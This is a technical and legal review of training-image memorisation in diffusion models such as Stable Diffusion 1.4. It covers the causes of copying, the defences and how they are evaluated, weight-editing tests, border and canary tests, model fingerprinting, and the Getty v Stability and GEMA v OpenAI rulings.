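Suppose all the weight is on one word in the middle of a long prompt. The narrowest curve the team used leaves about 40 per cent on that word and spreads the rest over nearby words. Doubling all the weights then brings the word back to about 80 per cent of its original weight. With a curve four times as wide, the word ends up with about 20 per cent after doubling. In both cases the total weight on the prompt doubles, so the prompt as a whole has more influence, but the word that triggered the copy has less.

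This method works mainly by changing the direction of the text signal. Joo and colleagues tested the effects of direction and strength separately in a variant of the method. Without a defence, the average similarity was 0.55. Changing only the signal's strength to match the defence lowered similarity to 0.50, while changing only its direction lowered it to 0.34. A strong text signal is a useful warning of copying, but copying can be reduced without weakening the signal.

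A third approach is to delay guidance. If guidance is off, the text signal for a trigger prompt stays strong for a while and then drops sharply. Jain and colleagues take this drop as the moment when the sample leaves the "attraction basin" around the memorised picture. Turning guidance on before the drop usually gives the copy, and turning it on afterwards gives a new picture. After a long delay, however, the picture may already have taken a shape that does not fit the prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried opposite guidance, which pushes the sample away from the prompt in the first steps so that it leaves the basin sooner.

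In *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Han, Kim and colleagues showed that the drop comes earlier for some starting noises than for others. Earlier work had assumed that the starting noise hardly mattered for trigger prompts. They found that a weak text signal at the first step predicts an early drop, so their program adjusts the noise before sampling until the signal is weak enough. With enough adjustment, the sharp drop disappears and guidance can stay on from the start.

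### Repeated end markers in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Kim and No examined how the text encoder prepares a prompt, which none of these methods changes. They found that much of the copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 depends on the padding added after a short prompt.

The model's text encoder, taken from CLIP, always receives 77 tokens: a start marker, the tokens of the prompt, an end-of-text marker and padding to fill the remaining places. A prompt of ten tokens leaves 65 places, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills by repeating the end-of-text marker.

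For each token, the encoder computes a list of numbers, called an encoding, from that token and the ones before it. The end marker comes after the whole prompt, so its encoding can summarise the prompt. CLIP's training matched only this encoding with images. Repeating the marker therefore gives the denoiser dozens of near-identical summaries of the prompt.

Kim and No tested each part by removing or replacing its encoding in 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a single training picture. The similarity scores in the table compare each new image with the model's normal output for the same prompt, and that output is nearly identical to the training picture.

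| Change to the encoded prompt | Similarity to the normal output |
|---|---|
| Remove the end marker | 0.95 |
| Replace the padding with the end marker's encoding | 0.85 |
| Replace the words and end marker with the average of the padding | 0.50 |
| Replace the words and padding with the end marker's encoding | 0.49 |
| Remove the words | 0.42 |
| Remove the padding | 0.07 |
| Remove the end marker and padding, keeping only the words | 0.04 |

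Removing the end marker barely changes the picture, because the padding holds the same summary. Removing the padding changes the picture completely, even though the words and the end marker remain. Removing the words often leaves a picture that still resembles the copy.

This is consistent with the finding that particular words trigger copies, because changing a word before encoding also changes the summary in every padding position. Kim and No removed the words' own encodings only after the encoder had computed that summary.

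Removing the padding is a crude test because the model never trained on prompts with empty places, and some of the images became incoherent. Kim and No got better evidence from a gentler change, filling the spare places with exclamation marks. Similarity fell to 0.14 and the CLIP score stayed at 0.32. Removing the end marker as well lowered similarity to 0.08 and the CLIP score to 0.31. The change takes no extra time and needs no detector.

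They also note that all the trigger prompts in the main public lists have fewer than 40 tokens, so each has more than 30 repeated end markers. This is weaker evidence, because many web captions are short anyway.

The padding explains how a prompt brings out a memorised picture. Duplication and distinctive captions are still needed to explain why the model memorised that picture and not the millions of others it also trained on with repeated end markers.

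### Where random words rank now

In October 2026, Joo and colleagues compared their method with five earlier defences, including adding random words to the prompt, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated ten images from each of the 500 trigger prompts. For each defence, the table shows one setting with a similarity between 0.23 and 0.28. CLIP scores here are on a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.30 corresponds to 30 in the caption experiments.

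| Defence | Similarity to training picture | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.544 | 0.301 | −0.01 |
| Spreading and strengthening attention | 0.233 | 0.277 | −0.19 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.277 | 0.274 | −0.26 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding | 0.253 | 0.264 | −0.33 |
| Cross-attention scaling | 0.266 | 0.263 | −0.25 |
| Opposite guidance | 0.240 | 0.241 | −0.66 |
| Six random words | 0.273 | 0.241 | −0.55 |

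Adding random words to the prompt ranks last or close to last. Six words reduce the CLIP score by about 0.06, more than twice the loss from adjusting the starting noise for the same reduction in copying. Only opposite guidance does comparably badly. Adding fewer words lowers the CLIP score less but also prevents less copying. Similarity is still 0.48 with one word and 0.42 with two. Adjusting the starting noise gives both lower similarity and a higher CLIP score than adding one or two words.

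The ranking is different on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Joo and colleagues tested with 219 trigger prompts. Six random words gave a similarity of 0.232 and a CLIP score of 0.236, almost the same as cross-attention scaling at its strongest setting (0.234 and 0.237). Random words also did about as well as adjusting the prompt's encoding. Adjusting the starting noise and the team's own method still did better.

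Joo also helped develop the starting-noise defence, so the same group developed the two leading methods and ran the comparison. An independent test would be useful, though random words would probably still rank low on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wen and colleagues had already found a better trade-off than random words in 2024, using models they fine-tuned on 200 heavily repeated pictures.

The comparison leaves out Kim and No's exclamation marks. In their own tests, that defence and cross-attention scaling scored about the same, at 0.08 and 0.09, and did much better than the adjusted prompt encoding, at 0.51, and random words, at 0.58. But the figure for the adjusted encoding looks too high, because Joo and colleagues got 0.13 from that defence at the same target setting. Joo and colleagues used different prompts and measured similarity to the training picture rather than to the normal output,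 but the two pictures are nearly the same for Kim and No's prompts, so the choice of measure should matter little. The two versions of the defence probably differed. The rank of the exclamation marks will remain unknown until someone tests them alongside the newer methods.

### What the defences do to ordinary prompts

A service that applies a defence to every prompt will mostly apply it to prompts that would never have produced a copy. Most early tests used only trigger prompts, so they could not measure how much a defence worsens the images from other prompts. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024), a benchmark with 3,000 trigger prompts for the first version of Stable Diffusion, also tests defences on ordinary photo captions.

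The table compares four defences at settings where 5 to 6 per cent of the images from trigger prompts still had a similarity above 0.5. Without a defence, 45 per cent did.

| Defence | CLIP score, trigger prompts | CLIP score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding | 0.269 | 0.321 |
| Cross-attention scaling | 0.254 | 0.304 |
| Six random words | 0.258 | 0.299 |
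| Six random numbers | 0.258 | 0.298 |

Random words, random numbers and cross-attention scaling all made ordinary pictures fit their prompts less well. Scores for how attractive the images look also fell. Hong and colleagues added this measure because some images made with a defence fitted the prompt but were distorted, and neither similarity nor the CLIP score revealed this.

In the published version of the paper, Hong and colleagues conclude that existing defences "notably degrade the overall performance" of diffusion models.

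The adjusted prompt encoding left ordinary pictures unchanged at every setting, probably because an ordinary prompt's text signal is already below the target, so the program has nothing to adjust. For trigger prompts, the strongest setting left only 0.1 per cent of images above 0.5, but it also lowered the CLIP score from 0.273 to 0.242.

Hong and colleagues also estimated how well a perfect defence could do by entering the trigger prompts into an image search engine and scoring the pictures it returned. These had an average similarity of 0.088 to the memorised pictures and a CLIP score of 0.310. A picture can therefore fit a trigger prompt well without resembling the training picture, but no defence they tested came close to achieving both.

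One of two later approaches, from Kim and No, was to look for a change mild enough to apply to every prompt. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, filling the unused positions after the text with exclamation marks left the CLIP score unchanged at 0.35, and also removing the end marker lowered it to 0.34.

Joo and colleagues instead applied their defence only when the detector flagged a prompt. With the detector set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary prompts, the average ImageReward for ordinary prompts barely changed, though it fell by 0.13 for the few that were flagged. Protection was weaker than when they defended every prompt, because the detector missed 211 of the 500 trigger prompts. Average similarity on the trigger prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.35, compared with 0.21 when every prompt was defended. Unreliable prompts on the list do not account for all the misses. When the team counted only cases where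 the undefended output had a similarity above 0.5, the detector still found only 55 per cent of them.

### Does editing the weights remove the picture?

Anyone who downloads an open model can switch off a defence that runs during generation, so developers who publish their weights would prefer to remove memorised pictures from the model itself. That would be fairly easy if each picture depended on a small, identifiable set of weights.

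NeMo, a 2024 method, looks for neurons in the cross-attention layers that respond unusually strongly to a trigger prompt, tests how each one affects copying, and deactivates those responsible. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) describes a method that prunes weights by setting them to zero. The method identified many of the same neurons from different groups of trigger prompts, and extraction attacks on the pruned models failed to retrieve training images. The paper concludes that memorisation occupies a compact and possibly unique part of the model.

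Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, similarly argue that memorisation is concentrated in a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They compared each head's attention with and without the prompt. For trigger prompts, a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers changed far more than the rest. Suppressing the three most affected heads in a layer reduced copying substantially, while suppressing three random heads reduced it moderately and suppressing the three least affected had almost no effect.

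These experiments show that certain neurons or heads are needed for a known prompt to produce its copy. The image could still be stored elsewhere in the model and be reproduced in other ways. Kowalczuk and colleagues, including all the researchers who developed NeMo, tested this possibility in *Finding DoRI*.

One study edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NeMo and with pruning, then counted how many memorised images the model could still produce, first from the original captions and then from inputs constructed for the test.

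| Model | Pictures reproduced from original captions | Pictures reproduced from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98% | – |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After pruning | 0% | 72% |

Both edits had stopped the captions from triggering the memorised pictures but left most of those pictures in the model. A specially constructed input might itself supply the picture, so the team applied the same procedure to pictures that the model had not memorised. The procedure reproduced almost none of them, and reproducing one reliably took at least ten times as much effort as reproducing a memorised picture.

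The team also found little evidence that a picture is stored in a fixed location in the model. Many very different inputs could produce the same picture, and the model's internal activity differed about as much between those inputs as between prompts for different pictures. NeMo and the pruning method selected different weights when they started from different inputs. Pruning ten times as many weights removed the pictures but badly damaged the model's other output.

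Kowalczuk and colleagues then briefly retrained all the model's weights. For the problem inputs, they trained it to produce new pictures with the same subject and style as the memorised ones but different details. Afterwards, the model could still reproduce only 2 per cent of the memorised pictures, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. Retraining only a small add-on to the model did not work.

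This is much better evidence of removal than a test on the original captions. It still cannot prove that a picture is gone, because the team tested the retrained model with the same kind of input they had used to retrain it. The method also requires a list of the memorised pictures, so it can't remove one that nobody has discovered.

Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found another problem with these edits, using ordinary trigger prompts. Their measure, FB-Mem, separates each picture into foreground and background. It first compares the whole generated image with a training picture, then the two foregrounds, then the two backgrounds, and records the first match. A copied product in a new setting therefore counts as a foreground copy, even if the whole-image score is low. Separating the two also lets researchers treat a copied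 character or product as more serious than a copied plain backdrop.

By this measure, NeMo and pruning removed many whole copies but left partial ones, especially in the foreground. An edit can therefore pass a test for near-copies while the model still copies the main object in the picture.

Di and colleagues also generated 20 images from each prompt and found that the outputs from a single prompt matched as many as 17 different training pictures. Some of those pictures may be close variants, such as a shop's photographs of similar floors. Still, an edit aimed at one prompt and one picture may miss the others. The team therefore grouped similar prompts and deactivated all the neurons that NeMo had found for any prompt in the group. This reduced copying more than treating each prompt separately, but some whole copies remained.

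Di and colleagues compared the structural similarity measure behind FB-Mem with SSCD on 1,500 generated images that they had labelled by hand. Their measure distinguished whole copies from template copies with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for SSCD. At the usual thresholds, both measures were only about 65 per cent accurate at distinguishing template copies from new images, so counts of template copies are less certain than counts of whole copies.

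### How much depends on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Almost all the figures above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and largely from one list of prompts. Researchers keep using both partly to compare new defences with earlier ones.

The padding finding depends most directly on this model. Stable Diffusion 2.1 already fills the unused places in a prompt with a neutral token, so replacing repeated end markers would have no effect on it.

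Tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0 are a useful but weak check. Its average similarity on trigger prompts is only 0.29 before any defence, so there is less copying to prevent, and nearly all its known trigger prompts produce template copies, which SSCD measures poorly. The results on editing weights did carry over to this model. With specially constructed inputs, Kowalczuk and colleagues could still reproduce every memorised picture in their sample after NeMo and 53 per cent after pruning, compared with 6 per cent after retraining the whole model.

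Joo and colleagues also tested two versions of their attention method on DeepFloyd IF, which has a different text encoder and generates pixels directly, using the settings chosen on Stable Diffusion. One version cut template copies from 56 to 29 of 144 images, but ImageReward fell from 0.40 to 0.11. The other had given lower similarity and better images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on DeepFloyd IF it left 54 of the 56 copies. A defence that ranks first on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore do very little on another model.

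## Memorisation on purpose: planted marks, inpainting tests and single-image recall

A defence can stop a prompt from producing a copy of a training image without removing the image from the model. One way to check for a particular image is inpainting, which means giving the model part of the image and seeing whether it fills in the rest correctly. This test needs no trigger prompt.

The team that extracted the Lotz portrait from Stable Diffusion tried this on small CIFAR-10 models that take no captions. They hid the left half of an image and had the model fill it in 5,000 times from different starting noise. To pick out the most promising completions, they computed

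loss of the completed image in the tested model / its loss in a model that never trained on the original

and kept the ten completions with the lowest ratios. Dividing by the second loss removes completions that any model would find plausible. The team repeated this for 100 images, using models trained with and without each one. The ten completions were much closer to the original when the model had trained on it.

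Someone who already has part of a picture can use inpainting to recover more of it than ordinary extraction would. But a model can also predict the missing part from the visible part, as with half of a blue sky, without having memorised the picture. A good completion is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless a model that was not trained on the picture does worse.

### A border of random brightness

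*SolidMark* describes a test in which the visible part gives no clue to the hidden part. Before training, a program draws a random number between 0 (black) and 1 (white) for each image and surrounds the image with a border of that shade, 16 pixels wide. After training, the tester supplies the picture and its caption and has the model fill in the border. The average brightness of the new border is the model's answer, and the picture counts as memorised if

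|answer − true shade| ≤ δ

where δ is 0.1, 0.05 or 0.005.

Testing for a random border avoids a bias towards plain images that has been hard to remove from pixel distances. Among 5,000 images generated from a CIFAR-10 model, most of the ten that the corrected distance ranked as the closest copies were blurry, plain-coloured pictures that resembled other plain pictures. Comparing the images tile by tile did not solve the problem. A random border is no easier to match around a plain sky than around a crowded street. The test also doesn't depend on a copy-detection network such as SSCD, which may be unreliable on images unlike the photographs it was trained on.

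Another advantage is that the tester can choose which picture to test. Similarity scores usually require the model to produce a copy first, which may take very many attempts.

The main limitation is that the test works only for pictures that had a border during training, so it can't show what an existing model has memorised. It can also miss a picture that the model reproduces without having learned its border. Duplicates are also a problem, because a program that doesn't recognise them gives each copy a different shade.

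### How many matches are lucky guesses?

A model that has memorised nothing will sometimes guess the right shade. If the guess and the true shade are both uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, they fall within δ of each other with probability 2δ − δ², which is 19 per cent at δ = 0.1. *SolidMark* acknowledges this but reports its counts without subtracting the matches expected by chance. The table gives the published counts, with the number expected from guessing in brackets.

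| Model and images tested | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 5,000 LAION images | 1,085 (950) | 557 (488) | 68 (50) |
| Model of CelebA without captions, 5,000 images | 924 (950) | 466 (488) | 37 (50) |
| Model of STL-10, a set of labelled photographs, 10,000 images | 1,879 (1,900) | 977 (975) | 81 (100) |
| Stable Diffusion design trained from scratch, 1,000 images with 10 copies each | 176 (190) | 91 (98) | 9 (10) |
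| The same model, 100 images with 100 copies each | 30 (19) | 10 (10) | 2 (1) |

The fine-tuned model did only slightly better than guessing. If its guesses clustered around mid-grey, chance alone could give up to 1,000 matches at δ = 0.1 instead of 950. The CelebA counts are no higher than guessing would give, although the paper presents them as evidence that the test works without captions.

A thinner border might have made the test more sensitive. In a separate comparison of models fine-tuned on 5,000 images, a 4-pixel border gave 1,475 matches at δ = 0.1, while a 16-pixel border gave 1,146.

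Chance matches also complicate a test on duplicated images. The researchers gave each copy of an image its own shade, tested the image ten times, and counted a match with any of its shades. At the strictest threshold, the share of images with a match rose from 10 per cent with two copies to 36 per cent with five. Ten random guesses would also match more often with more shades, about 18 per cent of the time with two and 39 per cent with five, so the rise is weak evidence that the test detects duplication.

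### Caption changes tested with the border

The researchers used the border to retest four ways of altering a caption when generating an image. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 bordered LAION images and altered the captions when prompting the model to fill in the borders. The similarity column gives the change Somepalli and colleagues measured in 2023 on a different fine-tuned model.

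| Change to the caption | Similarity score, 2023 | Border matches, δ = 0.05 | Border matches, δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding noise | −3.6% | −5.8% | −3.6% |
| Random words | −16.3% | −1.8% | +5.5% |
| Repeated word | −9.2% | −2.9% | +1.8% |
| Random number | −14.3% | −6.6% | 0% |

*SolidMark* concludes that none of the four methods meaningfully reduced this kind of memorisation. It suggests that the picture supplied for inpainting is a much stronger cue than the caption, so changing a few words has little effect. That is plausible and doesn't contradict the 2023 result. None of the four methods changes the model's weights, so they can make a picture harder to retrieve with a prompt but can't remove it from the model.

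However, the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement. The published percentages fit starting counts of 549 and 55 matches, whereas guessing alone would give about 488 and 50. Even a perfect defence would have lowered the counts by only about 11 and 9 per cent. The 6.6 per cent fall for random numbers is more than half of what was possible, but small enough to be due to chance.

The test also did not cover training-time methods such as multiple captions, which change what the model learns. A border test on two models, one trained with a single caption per picture and the other with 20, could show whether varied captions leave less of each picture in the model or only make it harder to retrieve.

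### Canaries

Developers can also plant whole images. A canary is an artificial example that a developer adds to the training data in order to check later how much the model learned about it. The team behind the CIFAR-10 inpainting test generated a pool of images made of random noise, added some of them to the training set, and left the rest out. After training, they ranked each planted image against the unused ones by the model's loss. The usual measure is

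exposure = log₂(number of images in the ranking / rank of the canary)

The maximum exposure in this experiment was 10, which means the canary ranked first among 1,024 images. Some canaries reached it after only two insertions. Exposure did not always rise with more insertions, perhaps because some noise images are harder to learn than others.

This test needs only one trained model, whereas the membership test on CIFAR-10 needed many. But the canaries are noise images, which look nothing like photographs, and the coloured digits planted in CIFAR-10 showed that a model can memorise such an outlier from a single copy. Canaries are therefore better for estimating the worst case than the risk to an ordinary picture.

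People who publish images can also plant marks in them to find out whether someone has trained a model on their collection. *SpectralCanary* (2026) describes a mark made of low-frequency patterns, which change gradually across a picture. The check combines scores from 30 images generated by the suspect model. The experiments include training sets in which another model has rewritten every caption. This is a realistic test because many developers now write their own captions, which could remove a mark that depended on the original wording.

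### Pictures retained without their captions

A model may retain a picture only in combination with its caption, or it may retain the picture by itself. *From Modes to Memories* separates these cases in Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the critical scale, the highest noise level at which a picture survives repeated denoising. The researchers computed it with a caption and again with an empty one:

caption gap = log(critical scale with the caption) − log(critical scale without it)

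A positive gap means that the caption helps the model retain the picture. To find pictures that need no such help, the team paired pictures the model was known to copy with five unrelated captions each. If a picture survives much more noise with no caption than with a wrong one, the gap is strongly negative, which suggests that the model retains the picture independently of any caption.

The team checked this by inpainting. They hid one quarter of a picture at a time and had the model restore it without a caption, ten times for each quarter. Pictures with strongly negative gaps tended to have smaller errors. A gap near zero is ambiguous, because the model may retain the picture in both cases or in neither. Some small errors may come from simple pictures that are easy to complete, which the team could not rule out because there was no version of Stable Diffusion trained without them.

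Searching the whole training set this way would take too much computation, so nobody knows how many pictures Stable Diffusion retains without their captions. Changing the captions of those it does retain would offer little protection against someone who already has part of the picture.

The caption gap can also show whether a picture and a caption belong together. The researchers compared correctly captioned pictures with pictures given another memorised picture's caption. The gap was larger for the correct pair 91 per cent of the time for whole-image copies and 94 per cent for template copies. The same test using the strength of the text signal, measured on a noisy version of the picture, gave 89 per cent for whole-image copies and 70 per cent for template copies.

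Another experiment showed that a model can retain its training images even when it almost never produces them. A model trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images produced only 4 copies in 50,000 samples. Yet when a training image was compared with an unseen one, the training image had the higher critical scale about 90 per cent of the time.

### Storing one image deliberately

In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) froze Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained a small "memory", aiming to make the model reproduce one image exactly. In most experiments the memory was eight lists of 1,024 numbers, which entered the denoiser through cross-attention alongside an empty caption. Training adjusted only these numbers, using the usual denoising loss on the target image. Most targets were images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated, so the model could already produce similar images.

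The memory learned the subject before it learned the exact picture. Early in training on a portrait, the samples showed the right person in varied poses, clothes and lighting. By step 2,500, every starting noise produced the target picture. Across 30 images of animals, vehicles and faces, the error in general content fell halfway to its final value about 21 times sooner than the error in exact appearance. A memory with a single list of numbers learned the subject on the same schedule but did not reproduce the picture exactly in the time allowed.

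The paper offers a simple model of this order. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the pictures that the model currently generates. Training then removes the remaining error in that feature at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)

If a fifth of the pictures show a face, the rate for "a face" is 0.16. If one in a thousand shows a head in a particular pose at a particular spot, the rate for that detail is about 0.001, or 160 times lower. Saglietti and colleagues do not claim that Stable Diffusion works this way. They also found that the early phase shrinks or disappears for targets very unlike what the model normally generates.

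As the copy became more exact, the memory became less useful for other purposes. The team tested this in three ways:

- **Editing.** They took altered versions of 20 targets, with changes such as a new pose or accessory, added some noise, and denoised them using the memory. An early memory kept the changes, while a late one undid them and brought back the stored picture.
- **Recognition.** They trained memories of 30 people from one picture each, then checked which memory gave the lowest denoising loss on new pictures of the same people. The best memories identified the right person about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy later fell towards chance, which is one in 30.
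- **Retrieval from text.** They compared 15 memories with written descriptions of their targets. The match was best in the early phase, although training had used no text.

These are small tests, mostly on generated pictures, but all three gave the same result. The team also saw the subject appear before the exact picture in FLUX.2, an image model, and CogVideoX, a video model.

### Personalisation

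Many people personalise image models with a few photographs, for example of a pet, so that the model can show the same animal in new settings. Some methods train only the encoding of a new word, while others change some of the model's weights. The user wants the model to memorise the animal but not the background, so a copy of one of the photographs counts as a failure.

Saglietti and colleagues' experiments suggest stopping training during the early phase, when the subject is recognisable and the rest of the image can still vary. They cite earlier work that recommended stopping personalisation early because quality levels off quickly. They found a similar early phase when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a single picture by training a small set of added weights, a common personalisation technique.

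Training on more images seems to make the timing less critical. At its best, the output of a memory trained on 50 images generated from the same caption matched the caption's own output about twice as closely as that of a memory trained on one image, and the match lasted longer. Personalisation usually uses far fewer than 50 photographs, so the benefit may be smaller there. It probably also depends on the photographs differing in everything except the subject.

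### Restoring damaged pictures

Restoration programs remove blur and noise or fill in missing areas. Many look for a picture that agrees with the damaged one and is probable according to a trained denoiser. If the denoiser has memorised the original from its training set, it can restore details that are completely missing from the damaged copy, as the CIFAR-10 inpainting test showed. General knowledge about photographs would not be enough to recover those details exactly.

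Memorisation is harmful when a model has to restore a picture it has never seen. In *Beyond MMSE*, Vert, Meanti and colleagues (2026) used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to train two models of the same size on CIFAR-10, one on all 50,000 images and one on only 5,000, which it memorised. They gave each model noisy pictures and searched for the most probable clean version. The model trained on 50,000 images gave cartoon-like results with flat colours and exaggerated edges unless the search stopped early. The memorising model gave clean, realistic pictures, but these were always images from its training set.

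In the one-dimensional example with training points −1 and +1, the memorising denoiser turned an input of 0.4 into almost exactly 1, while the smooth one gave 0.37. If the true value was 0.3, the memorising denoiser's error was ten times the smooth one's.

An error like this would be hard to spot in a photograph, because the wrong picture looks as good as a real one. With the cartoon effect, the user can at least see that something has gone wrong. Vert and colleagues attribute the cartoon effect to errors in the learned score, since the same search gave realistic pictures when they used an exact score built from the training images. To avoid it, they keep the model that generalises and stop the search before the cartoons appear.

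### Fingerprints that identify a model

Memorised prompts can help a company show that someone has copied its model. Developers can plant a watermark for this purpose, but they have to do so before releasing the model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, instead use prompts that already give nearly the same picture from any starting noise. The owner chooses four such prompts, generates four pictures from each with the suspect model, and averages the SSCD similarity between pictures from the same prompt. The result is compared with 50 ordinary prompts on the owner's model:

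t = (average for the four prompts − average for the ordinary prompts) / (s · √(1 + 1/50))

Here s is the standard deviation of the ordinary scores. A large t means the suspect model repeats itself on the same prompts as the owner's model. The team counted a match if the p-value was below 10⁻⁴.

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the fingerprint survived the removal of 30 per cent of the weights and was still present in three related models, including Realistic Vision. It also remained detectable when defences against copying were used. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁰ without a defence, 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ with random words added to the prompts, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ with either an adjusted prompt encoding or adjusted starting noise. Fifty prompts can't confirm the assumptions about the distribution of similarity scores on which such small p-values depend, but random words raised the p-value least, which agrees with other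 evidence that they are a weak defence.

A fingerprint must also distinguish models trained on the same public data. Huang and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 models that differed only in their random seeds, giving each image its own label and showing each model the same 500 images about ten times as often as the rest. The four labels that gave the most repetitive output in one model gave varied pictures in the other three. This is compatible with the earlier finding that different models memorise many of the same images, because the team compared only the four most repetitive labels from each model, and the models could share many labels with less repetitive output.

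The method gives owners a reason to keep some memorisation, since removing the memorised pictures would probably also remove the prompts that identify the model. Stable Diffusion 3, trained on deduplicated data, may have fewer such prompts. For that model, the team used specially optimised encodings instead of ordinary prompts. This requires control over how the suspect model runs, so it would not work on a service that accepts only text.

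## Getty Images v Stability AI: whether a model contains copies

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London in 2023. It alleged that Stability had trained the model on millions of pictures taken from Getty's websites without permission. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim and found for Getty only on a few generated images that carried its watermarks (*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, 2025).

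Getty had dropped most of its case before the trial ended:

- **Training.** Getty accepted that it had no evidence that anyone trained Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom.
- **Outputs.** Getty had alleged that certain prompts produced infringing pictures. Stability blocked those prompts, which gave Getty most of what it could have won.
- **Database right.** This claim depended on the other two.

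The court therefore never decided whether the training was lawful or whether those pictures infringed copyright. The judge later had wording added to the order to make this clear, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

### Must an "infringing copy" contain a copy?

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a UK rule that a business infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. People in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and Getty argued that the downloaded weights were articles of this kind.

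Getty argued that making the weights involved infringement because training required Stability to copy Getty's pictures onto computers. This argument did not depend on what the weights contained afterwards, and Getty did not claim that they contained its pictures.

Stability replied that an article had to be a physical object. The judge disagreed, because UK copyright law covers storage in "any medium", which in her view includes cloud storage.

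Stability also argued that an infringing copy must be a copy, and here the judge agreed. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held a copy of Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. The weights of Stable Diffusion had never held Getty's pictures, even briefly. Training on the pictures had changed the weights, but the pictures stayed in separate storage.

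The claim failed for that reason, but the ruling on physical objects could still help a later claimant. If someone proved that a model's weights stored a particular picture, the developer could not avoid liability just because the weights are intangible.

### What the weights store

The judge's reasoning depends on the premise that Stable Diffusion does not store its training images. One expert witness, Professor Brox, supported this premise by comparing file sizes. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the 3.44 gigabytes of the model's weights, so the weights can't hold all of it.

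The model's weights could still hold a few pictures. At a generous 100 kilobytes each, the 107 copied pictures reported in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* would take up about 11 megabytes, or 0.3 per cent of the model file. The size comparison therefore doesn't conflict with the extraction results.

In a more careful joint statement, the experts agreed that the weights do not "directly store the pixel values" of billions of training images, but that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some of them. Both sides also agreed on a technical summary, according to which a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images.

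If "store" means that someone can get a near-copy back, the general premise is wrong for at least some pictures. The finding about Getty's own pictures is stronger, because the High Court of Justice had no evidence that the model had memorised any of them, and Getty said its case did not depend on showing this. However, this lack of evidence does not show that the model memorised none of them.

In February 2023 a Stability employee wrote in an email that the company could not release any of the models it was then developing, partly because they replicated logos and copyrighted artworks. The judge cited the email when she considered what Stability knew, but the email doesn't identify the artworks.

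A claimant who relied on the published extraction experiments would also face difficulty because most of the known copies come from version 1.4. The judge held that Stability was not liable for the release of the 1.x versions on the web pages of CompVis, the university group that had developed the underlying method. Stability also offered these versions through its own online services, but nobody imported the model into the UK that way because it stayed on servers abroad. Stability was responsible for distributing version 2, but researchers have extracted far fewer copies from it.

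### Watermarks in generated images

Getty prints "Getty Images" or "iStock" across the preview pictures on its websites. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced a similar mark on new pictures. The judge found that this infringed Getty's trade marks when users of Stability's online services generated iStock watermarks with version 1, and when users generated Getty Images watermarks with version 2.

The first finding was based on two example images and the second on one, a picture of a Japanese temple garden. The judge said it was impossible to know how often this had happened. She found no evidence that any UK user had generated a watermark with either of two later models, Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6. She described Getty's success as "extremely limited in scope". She also dismissed a claim based on the reputation of Getty's trade marks.

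The watermarks show that the training data included pictures from Getty's websites, since the model could hardly have learned the mark otherwise. But the model need not have memorised any of those photographs to reproduce the mark, because the same mark appears on a huge number of different pictures.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) points out that Getty obtained watermarks with prompts that imitated the exact grammar and structure of its own captions. Few ordinary users would write such prompts.

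### The appeal

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal against her ruling on infringing copies, but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in 2026. That week, the law firm Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, which describes Getty as asking the court to find Stability liable for copyright infringement in the UK. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

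If the Court of Appeal accepts the argument Getty made at trial, even a model that has memorised nothing could be an infringing copy because of how its developer made it. Stability has accepted that it had the knowledge required for liability if Getty's reading of the law is correct. If Getty loses, a later claimant will probably have to prove that a model contains a particular work.

### Song lyrics in Munich

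In Germany, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had that kind of proof in its case against OpenAI. The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report that the court found a copy of copyrighted song lyrics in ChatGPT itself, and also held that reproducing the lyrics in its answers was an infringement.

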